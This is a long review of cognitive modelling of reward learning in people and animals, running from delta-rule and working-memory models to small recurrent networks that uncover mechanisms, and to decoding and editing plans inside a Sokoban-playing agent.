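Eckstein and colleagues modelled the picture task by combining the delta rule with working memory. The memory component stores each outcome immediately, equivalent to a learning rate of 1, but loses it quickly and contributes less when there are more pictures to remember. If a delta-rule model without this component is fitted to the data, good memory can appear as a high learning rate. Varying the number of pictures separates the two effects, because only working memory has a limited capacity.

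Collins used the same kind of task to test whether the slower component learns from reward. Each picture has two wrong keys, so when a participant makes an error, a researcher can compare how often they had already pressed each wrong key for that picture. Someone who learns from errors should more often pick the wrong key they have tried less. Participants clearly did so when there were few pictures, but this tendency had disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of six.

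Every combination of working memory and the delta rule that Collins tested predicted that people would keep avoiding their earlier errors, even with six pictures. This held even when the delta-rule component ignored errors completely, because working memory still learned from them, so the missing component had to counteract working memory.

The version that fitted best has a slow component that strengthens whichever key the person presses, whether or not it is correct. If a wrong key has a strength of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the delta rule lowers that strength to 0.36 after an error, while this component raises it to 0.46. Collins calls this component habit-like. Combined with working memory, it gave the best fit to all six datasets with accurate feedback, and a similar model fitted best in a seventh, where 34 people received feedback that was sometimes misleading.

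A model component that ignores reward can still produce behaviour that looks like reward learning. In Collins's simulations of a two-armed bandit, a habit component of this kind performed at chance on its own. When working memory had half the influence on choices, it led the learner to choose the better option often enough for the habit component to strengthen that option. The resulting policy resembled that of a delta-rule learner. Most two-option tasks can't distinguish this habit component from reward learning, because they have only one wrong option.

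Collins checked model and parameter recovery, but she does not claim to have ruled out reward learning. A model with all three components also reproduced the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse. Reward learning may also contribute more in other tasks. "Habit" needs the same scrutiny as "learning rate". *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks meant to measure habits and found no evidence of a common process in choices, response times, ratings or model parameters.

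### What better estimation can solve

Neural networks can help researchers estimate the parameters of a conventional cognitive model. Rmus and colleagues simulated many learners with known parameters and trained a recurrent network to infer them from each learner's choices and rewards. A researcher can then give the trained network a real participant's data. The network only estimates the parameters, and the delta rule remains the model of the person.

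Across four standard models, the network's average squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.67 for maximum likelihood and 0.35 for the method that adds assumptions about plausible values. Much of the network's advantage over maximum likelihood may therefore come from the range of simulated learners it was trained on, which has a similar effect to those assumptions. A network trained on a narrow range made large errors for learners outside that range.

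The network had a larger advantage where the likelihood is impractical to calculate, for example when a learner's attention lapses for unknown stretches of the task. In such cases its error was 0.21, compared with 0.62 for an older simulation-based method. Researchers can therefore fit and compare theories they might otherwise have avoided.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, compared a neural network with the Nelder–Mead method, a widely used search algorithm, on ten datasets from humans and animals. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but produced substantially different parameters, which Xiong and colleagues call parameter ambiguity. In the worked example, one method might give 0.3 and 3 and the other 0.15 and 6, so a study's conclusion about learning rates could depend on which method the researchers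 used.

Since fit could not show which estimates were better, the researchers compared them in other ways, and the network's estimates did better every time. According to another version of the paper, they lost less accuracy on new data and were less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. They were also closer to the true values in simulations with little data, and more consistent when the same person repeated a task.

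Better estimation reduces errors from a poor search or scarce data, but it can't supply information that the choices don't contain. In simulations by Rmus and colleagues, the standard method recovered one learning rate poorly, with a correlation of 0.53, and the neural network did no better, at 0.52. The two methods' estimates also agreed closely, which suggests that the model and the task limited recovery.

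Fitting the wrong model produced similarly misleading estimates with both methods. Rmus and colleagues simulated learners who infer from outcomes whether the good and bad options have swapped, then fitted a delta-rule model to their choices. The estimated learning rate varied with the learners' assumptions about how often the options swap and how often they pay out. The learners had no learning rate, so even a more precise estimate would not have measured one of their parameters.

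### Before a parameter's name can explain behaviour

A parameter can summarise choices without explaining them. The claim from a two-box task that adolescents learn less from unrewarded choices treats the learning rate as an explanation. To support that claim, researchers need to show that the parameter is recoverable, repeatable and similar across tasks, and that it changes when they alter the process it is supposed to measure.

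Recovery is the easiest of these to establish because it needs only simulations. Rmus and colleagues found an encouraging correlation of 0.88 for this learning rate, but how well it can be recovered depends on the number of trials and the other parameters in the model.

To measure repeatability, researchers have the same people do a task twice and usually calculate the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same estimate both times and close to 0 if the differences between people don't persist. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, 47 people did a four-armed bandit task twice. The correlations were 0.60 and 0.63 for the reward and punishment learning rates, but 0.01 for a parameter representing random lapses. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* found an average correlation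 of 0.43 across its tasks, which rose to 0.64 when a single model estimated both sessions together. In one task, three of the four parameters had a correlation of zero with either method.

Practice can also change the parameters. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, participants' sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled within three days of the first session, while their learning rate for reward fell. Sensitivity scales the effect of an outcome much as the inverse temperature does, so higher sensitivity can compensate for a lower learning rate when the model is fitted. The drop in learning rate might therefore reflect slower learning or this trade-off in the fit.

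Low repeatability also limits how closely estimates of a parameter can agree between tasks. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.6, even a trait they share perfectly would produce a correlation of only about √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.6. Researchers should judge agreement between tasks against such a ceiling, as Eckstein and colleagues did with their simulated participants. Day-to-day changes can't explain the weak agreement they found, because everyone completed all three tasks in one session. Measures of exploration may agree better across tasks than learning rates do. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports that exploration can be measured in three bandit tasks, although the reliability of its measures over six weeks ranged from 0.11 to 0.51.

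A parameter could pass all these tests and still be named after the wrong process. Someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions might produce the same misleading estimate every time. A manipulation that targets one process can expose the error, because only the parameter for that process should change. Collins varied the number of pictures to target working memory in this way. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to look for such effects in simple statistics, such as accuracy at each number of pictures, before fitting a model.

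Drugs often affect more than one process. *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought* (Dolan, 2025) describes evidence from a study that dopamine influences both effortful thinking and slower, habit-forming learning. If a dopamine drug changed a fitted learning rate, researchers couldn't tell from that change alone which process had changed.

Researchers could vary how often the correct box is empty in the adolescents' task. An empty box is more informative when the correct box is rarely empty, so the learning rate for unrewarded choices should then be higher, while the inverse temperature should stay about the same. That pattern would give researchers more reason to call the parameter a learning rate. The results from the picture task would still count against the general claim that this learning rate is lowest in adolescence, because there it kept rising into early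 adulthood.

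## What simple learning models miss and small networks recover

Modellers decide what goes into a classic learning model, whereas a neural network fitted to the same choices can pick up regularities that no one has identified. Researchers train these networks to predict recorded choices, not to earn reward. If the network predicted held-out choices clearly better than the classic model, that would count against the fourth premise, that the classic model's mechanism accounts for the predictable behaviour.

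### The size of the gap

Eckstein and colleagues measured the gap with 617,871 choices from 862 people. On each trial, a person chose one of four options and won up to 100 points. The options' payoffs drifted independently over a block of 150 trials, and most people completed five blocks. Every block had its own payoff sequence, which gave the networks more varied behaviour to learn from.

The researchers compared 48 variants of the delta-rule model. The best one has six parameters: a learning rate, an inverse temperature, a starting value, a rate of forgetting, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and a constant added to each update. Its predictive accuracy was 60.6% on people whose choices the researchers hadn't used for fitting, compared with 68.3% for a recurrent network and 25% for guessing. More sophisticated networks, including transformers, gave results similar to the recurrent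 network's. The recurrent network's advantage grew with the amount of training data, so 68.3% may understate how predictable the choices are.

A symbolic model can come much closer than this. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) used data from 20 rats that chose between two options with drifting chances of reward. An earlier team had worked intensively on a handcrafted model of the same data, which combines fast reward-seeking, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow component that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The best networks predicted the rats' choices only slightly better than this model. But that team had derived the model's structure from these rats' behaviour, an advantage that a textbook delta rule doesn't have.

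### Replacing the parts of a learning model one at a time

A recurrent network's better score doesn't show which assumption of the classic model is wrong. To find out, Eckstein and colleagues started from their best handcrafted model, which adds the outputs of a reward module and an action module, and relaxed its assumptions step by step. The table lists what the reward module can use to calculate the new value of the chosen option. They changed the action module in parallel.

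| Model | What the reward module can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best handcrafted model | The reward and the option's old value, in a fixed linear equation | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The same two numbers, in any formula a network can learn | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The reward and the old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The reward and a learned memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
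| Unrestricted recurrent network | All earlier choices and rewards together, with no modules | 68.3% |

Letting the network learn its own formula gained only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers plotted the learned formula, the new value rose almost in a straight line with both the reward and the old value, much as in the delta rule, so the equation was not the problem. This result counts against many refinements of the delta rule, such as versions in which large rewards have proportionally less effect, because RL-ANN could have learned any of them.

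Adding the values of the other options gained 4.6 points. A model with this information can treat a win of 50 points differently when the alternatives are worth about 10 than when they are worth about 90.

Memory-ANN gained another 2.9 points by separating memory from choice. In the delta rule, an option's value both stores past rewards and drives the next choice. Memory-ANN adds variables that record the history of rewards and change how the reward module evaluates the next reward, but don't drive choice directly. The action module has a similar memory for past choices. The model still applies the same update to every option, lets the values of unchosen options decay at a constant rate, and keeps choices out of the reward module and rewards out of the action module. Despite these restrictions, it predicted as well as the unrestricted network on this task.

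The researchers then probed Memory-ANN's trained reward module. It converts each reward directly into a value along an S-shaped curve. It doesn't calculate a prediction error because it has no access to the option's old value. The module's memory changes the shape of the curve, and the most important component of that memory controls the steepness, which determines how much a difference in reward matters. This component rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones. It also correlated with how fast people responded, although the model was not fitted to response times. Other components track either the last few rewards or the entire history.

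Simulated behaviour also suggests that the extra memory matters. Suppose one option pays 40 and then 60 points, while another pays 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule values the first option at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, because the older reward still contributes to the average. People, however, were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff had just risen than with one whose payoff had just fallen, as if they expected the rise to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this pattern, but RL-ANN and the handcrafted model did not.

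People also tended to try all four options one after another. Their choices contained 5.37 such cycles on average, compared with 4.62 for Memory-ANN, 3.87 for Context-ANN and 2.68 for RL-ANN. The difference between people and Memory-ANN, the closest model, was statistically significant.

The architecture that predicts best may depend on the task. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applied several of these hybrid models to people and other primates on tasks in which the good and bad options swap, and Context-ANN had the highest accuracy. A separate memory may be more useful when payoffs drift over a wide range than when the learner mainly has to notice a swap, but testing this directly would require the same people to do both tasks.

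### Plotting a preference against its change

Memory-ANN's modules have named inputs and outputs, but researchers can understand the network inside each one only by probing it. Ji-An and colleagues instead made the whole network small enough to plot. They fitted networks to eight animal and human datasets from six tasks and compared them with more than 30 classic models on the animal data and more than ten on the human data.

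| Task | Subjects | Units needed for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two options that swap roles | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 |
| Simplified two-step task | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 |
| Two-step task in which the transitions also swap | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options whose chances of reward change | 1,010 people | 5–20 |
| Four options with drifting payoffs | 918 people | 5–20 |
| Original two-step task | 1,961 people | 5–20 |

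Ji-An and colleagues scored the models by their average log-likelihood per held-out trial. A network scored best in every dataset. A network with a given number of units also beat every classic model with the same number of dynamical variables, the quantities that change from trial to trial. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements were numerically small.

To interpret a network with one unit, they express its current preference between options A and B as a single number:

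L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

L is 0 when the model is indifferent and 2 when it chooses A with probability 0.88. A plot called a phase portrait shows the change in L on every trial against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome.

A classic model shows how to read one. In the version of the delta rule with a single variable, the value of B is always minus the value of A, so L equals 2βQ(A). After the model chooses A and receives reward r, its preference changes by

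ΔL = α(2βr − L)

With a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3, the changes are as follows.

| Current preference L | Change after A is rewarded | Change after A is not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.8 |

Each column forms a straight line whose slope of −0.3 shows the learning rate. Each line crosses zero at the preference the model would settle on if the same event kept happening. Repeated wins on A lead to a preference of 6, and repeated losses lead to indifference.

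A learner that uses Bayesian inference produces a different plot because it tracks the probability that A is currently the better option. If the good option pays out 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, a loss on A is exactly as informative as a win on B, so those two curves coincide and the learner never settles at indifference. Surprising wins also have less effect than in the delta rule, where a win causes the largest change when the option's estimated value is low. Ignoring the chance that the options have swapped, a win on A raises the Bayesian learner's probability that A is better from 50% to 70%, but only to 4.5% if it starts at 2%.

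The one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices looked more like the delta rule. Losses moved it towards indifference, and surprising wins had large effects. But its lines were curved, which means the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. When the preference was strong, losses on A and losses on B also had different effects, which suggests the tendency to repeat a choice varied with the preference. Repeated wins on A and on B also led to preferences of unequal strength. None of the classic models in the comparison had these last three features.

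Ji-An and colleagues used the networks to identify an effect in the two-step task that they call reward-induced indifference. A reward after a rare transition should push model-free learners and planners in opposite directions, but in several rats and mice it moved the preference towards zero. Animals with a stronger effect tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62). This makes the effect less likely to be an artifact of fitting, though it doesn't show that indifference caused the better performance.

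Networks with two units need a map with one axis per unit and arrows that show how both numbers change after each event. For one monkey, the map showed that the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option. With a drift rate of 0.3, the rule is

Q(A) becomes Q(A) + 0.3(Q(B) − Q(A))

Suppose A is worth 0.8 and B 0.4. Two losses on A lower its value to 0.392 under the delta rule, so the animal should now slightly prefer B. Under the drift rule they lower it to 0.596, and further losses would bring it closer to 0.4 but never below, so losses on A alone can't make the animal prefer B.

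Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classic model by hand. The new model predicted the monkey's choices better than models with the usual kinds of forgetting. It did almost as well as the two-unit network that had exposed the gap in the classic model, and it was still a readable equation. Other researchers have automated the step from network to formula.

These maps are hard to draw for more than two units. For larger networks, the researchers used regression to estimate how each preference changes as a linear function of the current preferences. When people chose among four options, for example, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options they hadn't chosen. Adding mechanisms like this to the classic models improved their predictions too.

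Small networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classic models, and with less data they did worse. If a network fitted to 200 trials shows no advantage, a researcher can therefore conclude little about the classic model. To reduce the amount of data needed, Ji-An and colleagues used distillation. They trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a small network to match its choice probabilities for one subject. A predicted probability of 0.8 for option A contains more information than a record that the animal picked A. With distillation, the small network needed only 350 trials from a representative mouse to beat the best classic model.

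### A cost on carrying information

Even a network with few units may spread several quantities across all its units. Miller and colleagues tested this by fitting ordinary two-unit networks to simulated learners. When the learner used the delta rule, the units often matched the values of the two options. When it used the actor-critic algorithm, each unit mixed the algorithm's two variables.

Their alternative, the disentangled recurrent network, makes such mixing expensive. It has five variables, each with its own small network to update it. All the variables, and all the inputs to the small networks, pass through noisy channels. A channel multiplies its input z by a number m and adds random noise with variance σ. Training adjusts m and σ, and the channel incurs a cost:

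cost = ½(m²z² + σ − 1 − ln σ)

This formula measures how far the channel's output is from pure noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the output contains nothing but noise and the cost is 0. If m is 1 and σ is 0.01, an input of 1 gets through almost unchanged and costs 2.31. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × (total cost of all channels)

A channel stays open only if the information it carries improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for using it. This favours variables that each track one quantity. Suppose behaviour depends on a running average of rewards and on a habit of repeating choices. If two variables each hold a mixture of both, each needs a channel for choices and a channel for rewards. If one variable holds the average and the other holds the habit, the first needs only the reward channel and the second only the choice channel,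 so the network can make the same predictions with a smaller penalty.

The method recovered the structure of simulated learners. Miller and colleagues simulated 1,000 sessions of 500 trials with a delta-rule learner whose learning rate was 0.3. After training, only two of the network's five variables had open channels. Each closely tracked the value of one option and changed only when the learner chose that option. For the actor-critic learner, the network again kept two variables. One tracked average reward regardless of choice and received only rewards as input. The other tracked the preference between the options and received choices, rewards and the first variable, as in the actual algorithm.

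With real rats, the number of variables depended on λ. For one rat, a network with λ = 0.03 used a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with repetition. At λ = 0.01, the network also used a slower variable that tracked only repetition. At λ = 0.003, it added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two updated. The handcrafted model also has a very slow component, but that component only contributes additively to the choice. Across all 20 rats, networks with λ = 0.003 predicted about as well as the handcrafted model, and those with λ = 0.001 did slightly better.

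*Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game* (Liu, Miller and Seo, 2024) applied the method to three monkeys playing matching pennies. A monkey earned juice if it looked at the side its computer opponent chose. The opponent exploited any pattern in the monkey's behaviour, so the ideal strategy was to choose at random. The networks matched the monkeys' choice patterns better than a delta-rule model with forgetting.

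For one monkey, the network used four variables. Two slowly accumulated the monkey's choices and the opponent's. A third tracked recent repetitions and reset when the monkey switched sides. The fourth used this record to favor switching after a run of identical choices, especially after a loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the slow habits save effort while the fast variables make the monkey harder to exploit. A delta rule with forgetting has no equivalent of the fast variables.

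### The number of internal variables as a measure

The number of dynamical variables is a natural way to compare the interpretability of equations and networks, because it applies to both. Ji-An and colleagues also use it to describe behaviour, whose dimensionality they define as the smallest number of summaries of the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible. They estimate this by adding units to the network until predictions on held-out data stop improving. The estimate was one or two for most animals in the two simpler tasks, and ranged from one to four for the mice in the task with swapping transitions.

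A model with few variables is easier to plot, but its updates can still be complicated. For their one-unit networks, Ji-An and colleagues used a version with a separate set of weights for each combination of inputs, which means four sets in the task with two options and eight in the two-step tasks. In principle, a single number could store an entire history in its digits, with 0.1101 representing two wins, a loss and a win. The researchers therefore treat the number of variables and the flexibility of the update rule as two separate kinds of complexity.

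The count also depends on the dataset and on how much accuracy the researcher wants. When Miller and colleagues fitted ordinary networks to data from their 20 rats, a second unit raised the likelihood per choice by 2.16 percentage points. A third unit added 0.34 points, and the best network, with 13 units, was 0.53 points better than the one with two. A researcher could reasonably describe the rats' choices with two variables or three. Extra units can make predictions worse when data are scarce, so a low count may reflect a small dataset.

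Miller and colleagues count both the variables and the open inputs to each update rule. The delta-rule learner has two variables and four open inputs, and the actor-critic learner has two variables and five. This reflects what a reader has to keep in mind better than counting variables alone, since a variable that depends only on reward is easier to follow than one that depends on everything. They argue that sparse models are easier to inspect, more plausible to experts and easier to compare with brain recordings. They also call interpretability "ultimately subjective", and did not test whether readers predict a sparse network's choices more accurately.

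Memory-ANN would score badly on any such count, yet Eckstein and colleagues call it interpretable because they restricted what each module can receive and could describe a few components of its memory. A reader can learn from the model that people evaluate rewards in light of past rewards, but working out its next prediction by hand would be far harder than with the handcrafted model.

### Small tasks, difficult plots and repeated training

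These methods have mostly been tried on tasks with two to four options and simple outcomes. Ji-An and colleagues respond that such tasks are extremely common in neuroscience and psychology, and that their human datasets include a task with six actions. They accept that the approach may be hard to scale, and Miller and colleagues expect that considerably more complex tasks might require prohibitively large datasets. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* has begun to extend disentangled networks to a complex task with hidden structure. The small scale limits what the networks can show about learning in general, but it doesn't explain the classic models' shortcomings, because modellers designed those models for tasks like these.

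Reading the plots also takes training. A psychologist who knows the delta rule may never have seen a phase portrait, and Ji-An and colleagues concede that portraits can be difficult to interpret when a task has many inputs. Their regressions are easier to read, but they fit a straight line to each change and would miss the curvature that showed the learning rate was varying. A better safeguard is to turn the interpretation into an equation and test it on held-out choices, as Ji-An and colleagues did with the drift rule. Other researchers can then check the result without agreeing on what the plot shows.

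Training the same kind of network again may also produce a different mechanism. To test this, Miller and colleagues trained three networks for each of three simulated learners at nine values of λ. All the networks with the correct number of open channels also had the correct structure. The right value of λ was usually the largest one that still gave good predictions. For real animals, they recommend fitting several networks and inspecting each, since no one knows the true structure.

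Ji-An and colleagues report that networks trained on different parts of an animal's data made consistent predictions, and that the same strategies often appeared in different individuals. Consistent predictions are weaker evidence than consistent mechanisms. Eckstein and colleagues come closer to testing the mechanism. They found that the timescales of Memory-ANN's memory were similar across independent training runs, and they could recover these timescales from simulated data.

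Changes to the dataset and the surrounding model can alter the learned rule more than a new training run does. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) had earlier replaced the delta rule with a network in a model of 908 people on a similar four-option task. The learned rule was visibly distorted, with low values staying low almost regardless of the reward, whereas the later study found a nearly linear rule. The earlier model had no separate action module, and its data came from only three payoff sequences. The researchers also warned that the distortion might come from mixing people who paid attention with people who didn't.

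Differences between people could inflate the predictive gap. Suppose half of a group repeats its last choice 90% of the time and the other half switches 90% of the time. A model with one fixed tendency for everyone would predict only half of the choices correctly. A recurrent network could infer each person's tendency from the first few trials and then predict about 90%, even if nobody learned anything. Eckstein and colleagues fitted each model to the whole group, so their comparison is open to this objection. They reply that further analyses rule out differences between people as the explanation for their main results, and that the steepness of Memory-ANN's reward curve changed within individuals. They still accept that differences between and within individuals may both contribute. The animal results of Ji-An and colleagues are less vulnerable to this objection because they fitted a separate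 model to each animal.

The form of the network may also affect the plots. *Recurrent neural network dynamics may not purely reflect cognitive strategies*, a commentary on the work of Ji-An and colleagues, raises this concern in its title. The units in Ji-An and colleagues' networks use S-shaped functions, which can produce curved lines more easily than straight ones, and they note that the units' equations limit which dynamics a very small network can express. However, the networks matched the predictions of simulated delta-rule and Bayesian learners and needed the correct number of units to do so. The drift rule also improved a classic model without such units, so that finding doesn't depend on the network's form.

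Miller and colleagues say the most basic limitation is that a network fitted to behaviour may not match the mechanism in the brain. They see their method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with new experiments. For example, a researcher could set one of the network's variables to zero on certain trials, silence the corresponding activity in a rat's brain on the same trials, and compare how the network's and the rat's choices change.

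## Reading deep networks after reinforcement learning

To find out what strategy a network has learned from reward, researchers can fit a cognitive model to its choices, decode a variable such as a planned move from its internal activity, or change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The last two methods are much easier with networks than with people, because a researcher can record every unit and rerun a trial with one unit's activity changed.

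### Learning rules that networks acquire from reward

A reward-trained network can keep learning after its weights are fixed, as the networks of Flimm and colleagues did. Jane Wang and colleagues described such networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) and in 2018 proposed them as a model of the prefrontal cortex. They trained a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks, such as bandits with different reward probabilities, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusted its weights. Because the reward probabilities change from task to task, the network can get a lot of reward only if its activity tracks which options have been rewarded so far.

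A network with a single unit shows how fixed weights can implement learning. Suppose the unit's activity h changes after each reward r as follows:

h becomes 0.7h + 0.3r

This equals h + 0.3(r − h), which is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The algorithm that found the weights 0.7 and 0.3 may have adjusted them by a thousandth at a time, so the acquired rule can learn far faster than the algorithm that produced it. The acquired rule can also explore differently from that algorithm.

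*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) trains a network of this kind with another standard algorithm and notes that, in theory, any other would work. It adds that the network can also be seen as following one fixed policy in a single large task, in which it can't observe which bandit it is facing. Both descriptions are correct, so whether such a network "learns" during a bandit task depends partly on which description is used.

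Animals also learn progressively faster when they meet a series of tasks with the same structure. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites this as a parallel and describes an experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, during reversal learning. Improvement across sessions relied on synaptic changes in that region, while learning within a session relied on its ongoing activity. This matches the network's slow changes in weights and fast changes in activity, but the brain's activity could still follow a different update rule.

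### How network size changes exploration

Flimm and colleagues asked whether larger networks explore more like people. They trained 30 networks at each of six sizes and fitted a cognitive model to the choices of each one. In this model, the learning rate depends on how uncertain the learner is about the chosen option:

learning rate = variance of the estimate / (variance of the estimate + variance of the payoff noise)

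The choice rule is a softmax that adds two bonuses to each option's estimated value:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β[value + Φ × uncertainty + ρ × habit])

Here Φ is the exploration bonus, which favours options the learner knows little about, and ρ is the perseveration bonus, which favours options it has chosen recently. Habit is a running average of past choices.

Larger networks were more like people in their exploration bonus and inverse temperature. Only the largest networks, with 576 units, had an exploration bonus reliably above zero. It averaged 0.80, compared with 1.48 for people, and the data were inconclusive about whether the two groups differed. The inverse temperature rose from 0.118 in the smallest networks to 0.163 in the largest, close to the human average of 0.168.

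Repetition did not follow this pattern. The perseveration bonus was 15.9 in the largest networks and 10.9 in people. People's habits also reflected several past choices, much like those of the smallest networks, while the largest networks' habits depended more on the latest choice.

Suppose a learner is choosing between two options, A and B, and has chosen A many times in a row. A has an estimated payoff of 60 with an uncertainty of 5, and B has an estimated payoff of 57 with an uncertainty of 10. The probability of switching to B is 0.08 with the average parameters of the largest networks and 0.25 with the human averages, which fits people's higher rate of switching.

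The fitted model is a useful summary of the choices, but a positive exploration bonus doesn't show that the network contains a measure of uncertainty. In the model, uncertainty about an option grows the longer it goes unchosen, so a network that tended to return to options it hadn't tried for a while could also get a positive bonus. Flimm and colleagues also held each parameter constant over the 300 trials, which could hide a change from random exploration early to more directed exploration later.

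### Networks and monkey prefrontal cortex

Decoding is a way to look for a variable in the activity itself. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, compared recordings from two monkeys with 40 recurrent networks on a task with two options. One option was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the two swapped once per block. The researchers used a Bayesian model to infer when the swap had happened and trained the networks to switch a few trials later, as monkeys do, rather than training them on reward. The training procedure therefore produced the similar switching behaviour.

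The researchers compared patterns of activity in the neurons and the networks. They had recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at once in each session, and they used regression to estimate how strongly each neuron's activity varied with the probability that the options had swapped. These estimates define a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, which gives one number for "reversal probability" at each moment. They did the same for the networks' units.

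In both monkeys and networks, this number generally rose after an unrewarded trial, fell after a rewarded one, and peaked on the trial where the subject switched. In the monkeys, it was steady at the start of each trial and changed rapidly when the options appeared. A model given only its starting value predicted its course over the rest of the trial with an average error of 13% of the signal's amplitude.

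Some of the match depended on how the researchers set up the networks. The networks' activity was steady before a choice only when training required their output to stay at zero until then, much as the monkeys had to hold their gaze still. The networks also contained only inhibitory units, because a mixed network would have needed too much computer memory. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier network trained on reward showed a similar gradual shift across trials. By design, that network could not show the changes within a trial. Because different training methods led to the same shift, its presence in monkeys is only weak evidence of how they learned the task.

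The researchers then changed the decoded signal in the networks. Decreasing it delayed the switch, and increasing it before the switch made the switch happen earlier. Changes in a random direction had weaker effects. The researchers did not manipulate the signal in monkeys, but they found that natural fluctuations in the reversal signal coincided with opposite fluctuations in a signal for the current choice. This is consistent with a causal role, but a third process could drive both signals.

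### Reading planned moves in Sokoban

Researchers have traced an internal mechanism in much more detail in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well after training on reward. It has no component built to predict the consequences of moves, yet it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move.

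Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether a model-free agent plans. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all of these numbers three times before each move.

For every square, the researchers asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. They let the agent finish the level and used what it did as the correct answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each answer k a score:

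score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g contains the 32 numbers stored for the square, and w(k) contains 32 weights learned for that answer. The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. A second set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

For example, suppose each square has only two numbers, g is (0.8, −0.2), and the weights are (1.5, 0.5) for "right" and (−1, 1) for "never". "Right" scores 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and "never" scores −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, so the probe predicts a push to the right.

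A sufficiently powerful probe could compute a route from the positions of the walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the probes small, with 160 weights each, and by training similar probes on the board itself. The probes trained on the board did far worse, so the agent's activity must contain information about future moves in a form much easier to read than the board.

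Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of arrows. The maps usually showed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Over successive updates, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the maps became better predictions of what it later did.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a route had to spread back from the far end before it could affect the first move.

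Bush and colleagues say that a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the weakest because it comes mainly from individual examples, such as a map in which the agent abandons a blocked route for a longer one.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these maps, Bush and colleagues changed them by adding the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the numbers stored for a square. In the small example, adding the "never" weights changes g to (−0.2, 0.8), so "right" now scores 0.1 and "never" scores 1.0. The arithmetic guarantees this change in the probe's prediction, so the test is whether the agent moves differently.

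The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent and 25 with a short and a long route for a box, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

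| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better than random vectors in every layer, but in the first layer the advantage for box routes was only about 25 percentage points. Random vectors often succeeded too, perhaps because disturbing the short route is enough to make the agent try the other one. Their success rates also varied widely between sets of vectors. Very strong edits worked less well, which Bush and colleagues attribute to pushing activity into states the network doesn't normally reach.

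Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without waiting steps, the agent solved none of 200 levels in which a careless first push blocks a corridor. Adding a suitable direction to one square let it solve some of them, as extra time would have. But some edits to the second layer worked no better than random vectors.

### From probes to individual channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network of the same design and found that they could read its plans from its channels, without a probe. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board, so the network's three layers have 96 channels in total. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They identified 59 such "path channels", some for the next ten or so moves and others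 for later ones.
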